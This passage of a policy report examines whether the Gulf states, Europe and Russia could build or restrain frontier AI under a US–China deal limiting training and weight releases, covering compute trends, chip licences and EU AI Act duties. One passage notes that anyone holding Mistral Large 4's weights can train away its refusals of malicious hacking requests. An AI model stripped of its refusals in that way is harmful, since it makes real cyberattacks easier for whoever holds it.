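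Scher took a more direct approach. For each level of ability, he drew a line through the successive models that had reached it with the least compute so far. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year for the median level, and by about 60 a year in an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | What it covers | Wait for a hundredfold fall |
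|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | Frontier models, distilled ones excluded | 2.6 years |
| Scher, median | 16× | Catch-up, distilled models included | 1.7 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | The same | 1.1 years |

The last column is ln(100) / ln(r), where r is the yearly fall.

The high estimates are fragile. Scher's estimates for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, and a commenter on his post took the spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result, but conceded the point when Scher removed both and still got 16 and 44. Stronger objections are that newer models may be better prepared for the tests, and that reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which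 training figures don't show. Scher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's author guesses about 10 times, with a range from 2 to 50.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count, as one of Scher's checks shows. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall roughly 40-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, and Alibaba trained it partly on the outputs of its larger Qwen3 models, whose compute the comparison leaves out. An estimate that covers only pre-training, or that excludes distilled models, would miss most of this gain. Scher includes it deliberately, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can.

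That is reasonable as a description of the past few years, but it is harder to use for predicting what happens under a deal, which might make the teacher models unavailable. Nobody knows how much the rate would fall without them. Ho and colleagues got similar results in an appendix that included distilled models, which suggests that distillation doesn't account for all of the rate. But developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so any separation of distilled models from the rest is rough.

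In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade, and found that the largest gains grew with the size of the training run. Switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. They conclude that progress in algorithms has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones. Yet Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for one modest test score fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

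If better algorithms did little for small training runs, something else must have made those small models so cheap, most likely better training data and stronger teacher models. This inference combines results from two quite different methods, and Gundlach's experiments were tiny by current standards. If the inference is right, though, the gains outsiders enjoy are the ones most exposed to a cut-off.

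### If both powers stopped releasing weights

According to MacCarthy, China was moving in July towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, although Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 in August. Even if Washington and Beijing agreed that their companies would publish no new weights, copies already in circulation would remain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a developer may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy even of a model it never released.

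Adapters could still add new skills and better reasoning to the old base models for some time, but each round would probably bring smaller gains while frontier models kept improving.

Under a ban on releasing weights, outsiders could still distill open models, up to roughly the level of those models. Closed models would keep improving, and an outsider that could still buy access to them could train on their answers. The ban would therefore leave this route partly open unless it came with limits on foreign access to closed models.

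Developers that train from scratch would directly lose the least, and would become the only source of new base models outside the two countries. If an ability first required 10²⁷ FLOP, an outsider that can afford 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $14 million in rented computing, would wait between one and four years to reach it, based on the estimates in the table. Cheaper hardware would shorten the wait a little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which would cut a wait of 4.2 years to 3.4. Each new generation of frontier models would be harder to reach on the same budget, because the largest runs keep growing.

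The slow end of that range is probably the better guide, because Scher measured the faster rates while weights, teacher models' outputs and detailed papers were freely available. Even the slow rate depends heavily on published research. A ban on releasing weights would not stop companies from publishing their methods, though it might also reduce the number of papers, since Chinese developers often release the two together. *The Closing Window* argues that governments wanting to hold back AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research too, but concedes that this would be hard to enforce if researchers moved to states that refused to cooperate.

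The delay applies only to abilities that no released model has when the ban takes effect.

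## What are the Gulf states building, and who can restrain them?

If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the United Arab Emirates would be one of the few remaining sources of new open base models. Developers in Abu Dhabi train models from scratch and publish them along with the data and code. Saudi Arabia has put more effort into data centres than into models, and Qatar's models are small. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy their best chips from American companies under rules set by the US government. It can therefore slow their growth more easily than that of most outsiders, though it has much less control over the kinds of model they already know how to make.

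### The builders and their models

Two state-funded institutes in Abu Dhabi make the best-known Emirati models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes Falcon. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 series, sometimes with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Cerebras, an American chipmaker. The three also made Jais, a family of Arabic and English models.

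Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up a company, Humain, in May 2025 to build data centres and models. Humain took over ALLaM, an Arabic model that a government agency had started. Qatar's main model is Fanar, from a research institute at Hamad Bin Khalifa University.

| Model | Country | Release | Parameters | Licence | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | UAE | August 2023 | 13 billion | Apache 2.0 | From scratch |
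| Falcon 180B | UAE | September 2023 | 180 billion | TII's own, with limits on selling hosted access | From scratch |
| ALLaM 7B | Saudi Arabia | 2025 | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 | From scratch |
| Fanar 9B | Qatar | 2025 | 9 billion | Apache 2.0 | Google's Gemma 2 |
| Falcon-H1 | UAE | May 2025 | Up to 34 billion | TII's own | From scratch |
| K2 Think | UAE | September 2025 | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B |
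| K2 Think V2 | UAE | January 2026 | 70 billion | Open source | MBZUAI's own K2-V2 |
| K2 Horizon | UAE | September 2026 | 375 billion (23 billion active) | Apache 2.0 | From scratch |

Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and the developer cannot revoke it. Some larger versions of Jais and ALLaM started from Meta's Llama 2.

Falcon 180B was among the largest open models in 2023. TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens using rented Amazon machines, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is slightly more compute than DeepSeek used fifteen months later to train V3, a far stronger model. The Emirates could evidently afford a large training run in 2023, but TII's methods were well behind DeepSeek's later ones.

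Less evidence is available on ALLaM. ALLaM 2 7B scored 25.3 percent, about what guessing would produce, on *Pre-Flight* (2026), a multiple-choice test of aviation knowledge. One narrow test isn't enough to rank a model, and the benchmark's developers treat the result as an outlier. Humain also relies on foreign partners for its models. According to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*, it uses Nvidia's open Nemotron models in training Humain Chat, its Arabic assistant. In 2026 it signed an agreement with France's Mistral to develop sovereign AI for the region.

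### How K2 moved off a Chinese base

MBZUAI built the first K2 Think by fine-tuning a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. According to *K2-Think* (2025), its researchers chose that model because its size allowed quick experiments and because Alibaba hadn't tuned it for reasoning, so any improvement would show that their own methods worked.

Four months later the university replaced Qwen with its own base model, which it had described in *K2-V2* (2025). WAM, the Emirati state news agency, relayed the university's claim that the result was "fully sovereign" in *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026). K2 Horizon, a set of six models, followed on 3 September 2026. A ban on Chinese releases would have left the first K2 Think with an ageing base model, but it would do much less harm to K2 Horizon.

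The technical report, the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), gives enough detail to estimate the training compute. The largest model uses 23.6 billion parameters for each token and saw about 17 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (2.36 × 10¹⁰) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a quarter of the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and less than TII used to train Falcon 180B three years earlier. One of the six models is smaller, with 32 billion parameters, but took more compute (about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP) because all its parameters are active and it was trained on more tokens. Training all six took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $14 million in rented computing at $2 an hour. Over the same three years, the world's largest training runs grew almost a hundredfold, if they followed the trend Epoch AI found. The Emirates' progress since Falcon has therefore come mostly from better data and methods.

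Some of those methods are Chinese. For three of the models, the K2 Team copied the depth, width and arrangement of attention heads from Alibaba's Qwen3. The mixture-of-experts models follow a DeepSeek design, and the team took its first target for how much text the largest model should process at each step from DeepSeek-V3. The team could do all of this from Chinese papers, without using Chinese model weights. Software, largely other AI models, generated or rewrote about 10 trillion tokens of the training text, so even a model trained from scratch can depend on other developers' models.

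K2 Horizon's results are uneven. *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, from MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models, compares it with four other open models from the United States and China. K2 Horizon comes first or second in eight of the twelve tests of coding and software tool use. On a set of hard physics problems it scores 8.6 percent, against 20.9 for China's GLM-5.2. The developer made these comparisons itself, although many of the rival scores come from Artificial Analysis. On launch day Artificial Analysis gave K2 Horizon 47 points on an older version of its index, 30 more than the model's predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). A few days later, apparently on a newer version, Artificial Analysis gave it 31 points, against a median of 18 for comparable models.

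For a deal that limits releases, the openness of K2 Horizon may matter more than its scores. Most developers of open models publish little beyond the final weights. MBZUAI is also publishing 380 intermediate versions of the six models, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code. To repeat the largest training run, an outsider would need about 1.7 million H100-hours, or $3.3 million. They would also need people who can deal with unstable training, which forced the K2 Team to rewind that run to an earlier checkpoint 40 times. MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, defends the policy on principle in WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), arguing that important technology should be "built with the world, not kept from it".

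### The chip agreements

Since late 2023, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips bound for the Gulf. In May 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import hundreds of thousands of them, and the quantities have grown since.

| Date | Buyer | Quantity | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | G42 (UAE) | 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | First batch by May 2026, size not announced |
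| November 2025 | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | First shipment in late 2025 |
| July 2026 | Approved buyers in the UAE | No licence needed | Depends on orders |
| October 2026 | Humain | About 27,000 Nvidia chips (84 megawatts) | Planned |

A GB300 does roughly 2.5 times as much training work as an H100. If G42 devoted all 35,000 chips to one model, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, ten times the compute of all six K2 Horizon models. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of the largest today, would take eleven months. The November licences are therefore enough to train a much bigger Emirati model but not to compete at the frontier.

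Humain wants more than ten times as many chips as the November licence covered. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that the company expects to need 400,000 chips over four years, and Amwal describes a plan for up to 600,000 units in three.

Much of this computing will serve American customers. In Humain's October deal, 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed US client, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Amazon is to install and run up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, and xAI plans a Saudi site of more than 500 megawatts. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building a one-gigawatt data centre that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. In May, the Emirati ambassador to Washington said the first 200 megawatts were due "very soon", according to Khaleej Times'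 *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026).

The 2025 approval for the Emirates came with security assurances and joint oversight by the two governments. On 10 July 2026, the US Commerce Department removed the licence requirement for a list of buyers, through the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The list covers Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the Emirates still needs a licence.

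G42 and Core42 will lose their current status after 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or win a new approval. If G42 became a US company, it would arguably no longer be outside a US–China deal, because the deal could reach it through US law, as it could any company in California.

The list names neither TII nor MBZUAI. Its exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies, contractors or recipients of government grants, so a state-funded university might well need a licence for chips of its own. It could presumably rent computing from G42 instead. But Brian Egan, Michael Leiter and other lawyers at the firm Skadden warn in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) that a seller must check every end user of the chips, not only the purchaser.

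Saudi Arabia got no such exemption. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirates are now the only member of their group of favoured countries that doesn't belong to the international export-control regimes, and that neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel is in the group.

### Between two suppliers

G42 used to buy from both the United States and China. In December 2023 its chief executive told the Financial Times that it could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the group four months later. The Emirati ambassador reaffirmed that choice in May 2026, saying "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying" (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026). Huawei has tried to sell AI chips to the Emirates, according to the Russian trade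 site ServerNews, so the country does have an alternative seller.

Washington still requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if that company's computers are in the Emirates, according to a legal note on Mondaq.

Saudi Arabia has kept more ties with China. In 2024 a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco invested in Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, and in 2025 Aramco said it was running DeepSeek's model in its own data centre. Humain, however, has spread its chip orders mainly among American companies. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* describes systems from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Having several suppliers protects Humain against a shortage at Nvidia, but because all three are American, it doesn't protect Humain if Washington refuses an export licence.

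Gulf funds have also invested in American AI laboratories. The Emirati fund MGX was one of the four initial investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, and Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority among its investors in September 2025. The July rule links chips to investment, since Egan and colleagues note that companies on the approved list will have to file fewer mandatory notices with the US committee that screens foreign investment.

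The Gulf states' loyalty to Washington may not have paid off. After the Beijing summit in May, the US government reportedly cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies. Siddharth Yadav and Elizabeth Heyes of the think tank ORF Middle East argue that states that aligned with Washington hoping for preferential access may reasonably ask what they got for it. They suggest that India and the Gulf could form a "third pole". The Gulf did get access to the GB300, which is much more powerful than the H200, but its advantage over China shrinks each time Washington loosens the rules on chip sales to China.

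### What Gulf governments have said about limits

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration contains no limits on training or release.

Two Emirati developers, TII and G42, have gone further. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, they joined companies such as OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu in a voluntary commitment to set thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. G42's policy, published in February 2025, covers biological threats and hacking. MBZUAI, which has since trained the country's strongest open model, did not sign the Seoul commitment.

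No Gulf developer is widely known to have withheld a model because it was too dangerous. In 2025 Humain published a 7-billion-parameter ALLaM but offered the 34-billion-parameter version behind Humain Chat only as a service, which looks like an ordinary commercial decision. Gulf developers have also had little reason to withhold models on safety grounds, because stronger Chinese models were usually already available for download. If Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs, Gulf developers would lose that excuse, and MBZUAI would for the first time have to decide whether to release something nobody else had released.

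### How much hold does Washington have?

The Gulf is arguably the easiest outsider to bind, first because it still needs to buy so much. Humain needs approval for more than nine-tenths of the chips it wants, and G42's exemption expires in a few months. Washington could also act fast. The July rule took effect four days before its official publication and needed no public consultation, and a rule reversing it could presumably do the same. The Gulf states are also unusually simple to negotiate with because the main builders belong to the state or depend on its money, so an agreement with one government could cover nearly all the serious developers on its territory.

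K2 Horizon relied on American companies for more than chips. The K2 Team trained it on Nvidia H200s with Intel processors, backed up its checkpoints on Amazon's cloud and published the weights through Hugging Face. IFM also runs a laboratory in Silicon Valley, where its staff are subject to American law.

The counterargument is that using this power would badly hurt American interests. At the ratio of chips to electricity in Humain's October deal, the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could run about 1.6 million chips. Those would equal some 4 million H100s, more than all third countries together have today. American companies would operate much of the campus, so a cut-off would strand their investments. The Emirates have also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and they helped Washington in its 2026 war with Iran. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator,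 also points to a private interest, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company.

China's offer is a weaker source of bargaining power. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and its own developers want those chips. Huawei could probably supply enough chips to keep a Gulf developer working, but not enough to fill a five-gigawatt campus.

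Washington still has more leverage than the Gulf states if a deal limits training. Without American consent, a Gulf state can't get enough chips to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. The US government could block the export of the chips, or tell the American companies running the data centres not to rent out chips for such a run.

No plausible tightening of export rules would stop MBZUAI from training more models to release. It could repeat its K2 Horizon run in about ten weeks on 1,000 chips of the kind it already uses, and better methods will get it a stronger model from the same machines next year. The Emirati government could limit releases because it funds the university, but it would need a reason to. Washington has used chips to obtain investment, security guarantees and distance from China, but the July rule doesn't restrict which models an approved buyer may train or publish. The US government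 would have an obvious opportunity to add such a condition before 6 April 2027, when G42 has to become American or ask for its exemption again.

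## Would Europe accept limits agreed by Washington and Beijing?

Europe would probably accept some kinds of US–China deal and resist others, above all one that stopped companies from publishing model weights. The president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has endorsed a slowdown, but Europe's leading developer, the French company Mistral, opposes any slowdown. The EU can already order a developer to keep a dangerous AI model off its market, whatever Washington and Beijing agree, but EU law does not cap how capable a model may become.

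### Mistral Large 4

Mistral offered Large 4 as a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Anyone may run the model, train it further and use it commercially, but a company that wants to sell access to it as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral released the model's predecessor, Large 3, under the looser Apache 2.0 licence, but without its training data or code, according to the European Open Source AI Index. At the end of October, Mistral had yet to publish a detailed technical report on Large 4, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

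The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. On general tests it is well behind the best Chinese open models, but the gap is much smaller in hacking, the ability that most worried Washington. Mistral reports a score of 51 percent on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and patch flaws in software. The best Chinese open model in Mistral's comparison scores 57. Comparisons with closed models mean less, because several, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, refuse to do the task in one of the index's tests and so score close to zero on it.

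Before publishing the weights, Mistral let security companies and public authorities test a version with lighter moderation. In Mistral's own tests, the final model refused 96.6 percent of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate among the open models tested. But anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and Mistral admits that the model could make real attacks easier.

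Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, told Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* that most Chinese laboratories use two or three times as many, and the largest competitors several hundred thousand or more. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistral's cluster would reach that total in about a month if each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 2.5 times as many as an H100. Mistral hasn't said how long the training took, but the further training after the preview alone lasted three weeks, so Large 4 has quite possibly crossed the threshold.

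Mistral is also growing fast. It raised €3 billion in September and eventually aims to have a gigawatt of computing capacity, shared between customers and research. At the ratio of chips to power in its present cluster, a gigawatt would run about 400,000 chips. If Mistral used them all to train one model, it could match today's largest training runs, about 10²⁷ FLOP, in a month.

Mistral has a strong commercial reason to keep publishing weights. Lample says some customers can't get closed models for their own cyber defence, or get them only with tight limits. Washington's June order to Anthropic also showed foreign buyers how suddenly access can end. His colleague Pierre Stock told Journal du Net that once a model is published, nobody can ever cut it off, because copies are all over the internet. A limit on releases would remove Mistral's main advantage over better American models.

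### The publicly funded models

European governments have paid for models that are more open than Mistral's but much weaker.

| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| EuroLLM 22B | European universities and companies | 2025 | 22 billion | 4 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
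| Large 4 | Mistral | October 2026 | 1 trillion (49 billion) | Undisclosed | Possibly above 10²⁵ |

The compute figures for the two public models come from the formula 6 × N × D. Renting H100s for the Apertus run at $2 an hour each would cost about $9 million.

The Apertus team published its code, its intermediate checkpoints and the means to reconstruct its training data. It left out text from websites whose owners objected, even if they objected only after the text was collected. The team claimed results close to the best among fully open models, a much weaker field than open-weight models in general.

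A third project, OpenEuroLLM, brings together about 20 universities, companies and computing centres to build models in all the EU's official languages. It began in February 2025 with a three-year budget of €37.4 million, one-eightieth of what Mistral raised in a single round.

None of these projects is likely to break a limit set near the frontier. If one did, the governments that pay for it could stop it by cutting its funding, an option they don't have with Mistral.

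### What EU law requires of a developer

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that generates text normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. A developer's duties depend on the model's licence and whether it poses "systemic risk".

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
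|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
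| Protect the model against theft and tampering | No | No | Yes |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

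A developer that crosses the threshold loses the open-source exemption, so publishing the weights doesn't excuse it from testing. Mistral's Large 4 may not qualify for the exemption in any case. Under the Commission's guidelines, the exemption covers only licences that let anyone use, modify and share a model without paying. A licence that requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses doesn't qualify, and Mistral's terms for selling hosted access seem to require one. Mistral doesn't state in its documents how it classifies the model, as news.at points out.

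Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. These companies set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk, covering weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and commit not to release a model that exceeds them, which is the closest European rules come to a limit on capability. Mistral signed the code in July 2025, according to Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*. The same month, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other business leaders in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act by two years.

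### What Brussels can and cannot stop

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also restrict a model's sale, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

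The early notice is more useful than a recall because it can give the Commission time to examine a model before its developer publishes the weights, which a recall can't retrieve. If the Commission found that the next Mistral model made serious attacks much easier, it could restrict the release on its own authority, without a US–China agreement.

The Commission could not use its powers under the AI Act to enforce a general cap. The Act does not limit the size of training runs, and developers may make a model as capable as they like if they test it and deal adequately with the risks. The Commission can move the 10²⁵ threshold, but that changes only which developers have to do the tests. To make a US–China cap binding in the EU, it would have to propose new legislation and get the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal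 to law. The Act also excludes systems built exclusively for military use, which matters because Mistral signed an agreement with the French armed forces ministry in January.

Switzerland and the United Kingdom have no law comparable to the EU's AI Act. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to adapt existing laws sector by sector. Britain relies on its existing regulators. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release. Swiss and British developers must follow the AI Act when they offer a model in the EU, but the EU can't forbid them to release it at home.

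### Who objects to what

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of AI capabilities until developers can control them. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) summarises the three stages of his proposal: independent evaluators inside companies, coordination among laboratories in democracies, and eventually international coordination that includes China. Amodei repeated the call in early December, according to *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026).

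Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, backed him on 16 September in her annual State of the Union speech. She warned that adversaries would soon have models capable of hacking "on a level we never thought possible". Reuters, in Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), described her as supporting a pause, which goes further than she proposed. In its own summary, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission endorses voluntary restraint, undertaking only to discuss with the main laboratories how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts".

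Von der Leyen also argued that Europe doesn't need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, call this a major shift from 2025, when European AI was supposed to be essential to the continent's independence. If she means it, Europe would lose little from a cap on frontier training. But in the same speech she said Europe needs its own AI capabilities, particularly for national security, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

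Eight member states also backed a call at the UN General Assembly for control of frontier models. France and Germany have made no widely known statement on how they would treat a limit agreed by Washington and Beijing, but their record suggests some resistance. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, they joined Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They were full participants in that negotiation, so they were objecting to the rules themselves rather than to being excluded.

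Britain might follow Washington more readily. Its government promised in 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models but has not yet passed such a law. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

Mensch opposes limits outright. His answer to Amodei was "Don't pace", according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l'appello a rallentare di Amodei*. On 29 September he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence" of some competitors (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He told the radio station France Inter that the main danger was that two or three companies would control the technology (ABC Color, 2026, *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA*). He doubted that people could lose control of AI, because it is only software and its operators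 can switch it off. That is hard to reconcile with open weights, which Stock praises because nobody can cut them off.

Complaints about Europe's exclusion from the talks come mostly from analysts. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues in The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that Europe has no seat at the talks even when they concern the pace of AI development. She says the AI Act already provides for the evaluations, incident reports and thresholds Amodei wants, but neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to use it. Without leverage, she writes, European rules amount to "a customs regime for other people's technology". Lionel Laurent, in a Bloomberg column relayed in Adevărul's *Europa riscă să ajungă „aperitivul” din meniul lui Trump și Xi*, predicts that the EU might apply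 whatever pace the two powers set. Neither writer objects to slowing down itself.

The Commission has avoided the subject in public. It made no comment on the September summit in Washington, according to The Business Times' *No seat, no cards at the table*. In November it declined to assess the results of Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin, according to Fakti.bg's *Brussels Does Not Comment on Trump’s Friendships*.

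Some European researchers want much stricter limits than von der Leyen does. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, wrote that governments may eventually remember that "their voters prefer not to be dead", a line quoted in The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*. The Amsterdam-based Existential Risk Observatory has proposed a treaty under which countries would halt training if the risk of losing control became unacceptable. People with these views might well welcome a US–China cap, even though Europe had no part in writing it.

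### Holdout, follower or negotiator?

Europe would readily join a system of incident alerts. The AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, and the Commission is working on early warning with Canada and Britain. Shared testing would be almost as easy to accept. European law requires testing but leaves much of the method open, so the Commission could adopt a good American or Chinese test without new legislation. If Europe objected to either measure, it would be because it had been left out.

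A limit on training would divide opinion more, and much would depend on its design. If Washington and Beijing capped training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, Mistral would probably gain for some years, because it is far below the cap and could keep growing while the leading American developers could not. A deal that slowed every developer by the same proportion would keep Mistral permanently behind. Mensch's public statements don't distinguish between these two designs, although only the second would clearly hurt his company.

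Europe is most likely to hold out if the deal limits the release of model weights. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, Mistral would probably become the strongest open developer in the world, and customers who wanted a new model that no foreign government could withdraw would have reason to turn to it. Mistral would also find it easier to improve its models than most developers outside the deal, since it trains from scratch and says it has relied on distillation much less than its competitors. France has both military and industrial reasons to protect the company.

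The Commission could still block an individual model it considered dangerous, but France would probably fight a general ban. The EU also could not sign for all its member states, because each remains responsible for its own national security. A deal presented as a security agreement would therefore need France's written consent.

Europe has bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. So far, Europe has not used that power to ask for a seat in the negotiations. The European Commission plans to work with Canada and Britain on testing and verification, which would prepare it to check a US–China deal but would not give it a say in setting the limits.

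## What can Russia and other sanctioned states build?

Sber, Russia's largest bank, is controlled by the state. On 26 November 2026 it published the weights of GigaChat 4, a 708-billion-parameter model. The US government has blocked nearly all dealings with Sber since April 2022, and American companies may not sell it advanced chips. Russia can evidently still train large models, although Sber's models are behind the Chinese ones that anyone in Russia can download. Iran, North Korea and Belarus face similar bans and have published nothing comparable.

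### Sber's GigaChat models

GigaChat 4 uses 41 billion of its parameters for each token. According to Faisal (2026), in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*, Sber released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Mistral's terms for Large 4 are stricter.

| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters (active) | Licence | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM 100B | Yandex | June 2022 | 100 billion | Apache 2.0 | From scratch |
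| YandexGPT 5 Lite | Yandex | February 2025 | 8 billion | Yandex's own | From scratch |
| T-pro 2.0 | T-Bank | July 2025 | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | Sber | November 2025 | 702 billion (36 billion) | MIT | From scratch, according to Sber |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | Sber | March 2026 | 702 billion (36 billion) | MIT | GigaChat 3 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | Sber | July 2026 | 432 billion (28 billion) | MIT | Sber's own base model |
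| GigaChat 4 | Sber | November 2026 | 708 billion (41 billion) | MIT | No foreign base disclosed |

The MIT licence for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra rests on a Telegram announcement, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra Publicly Released*.

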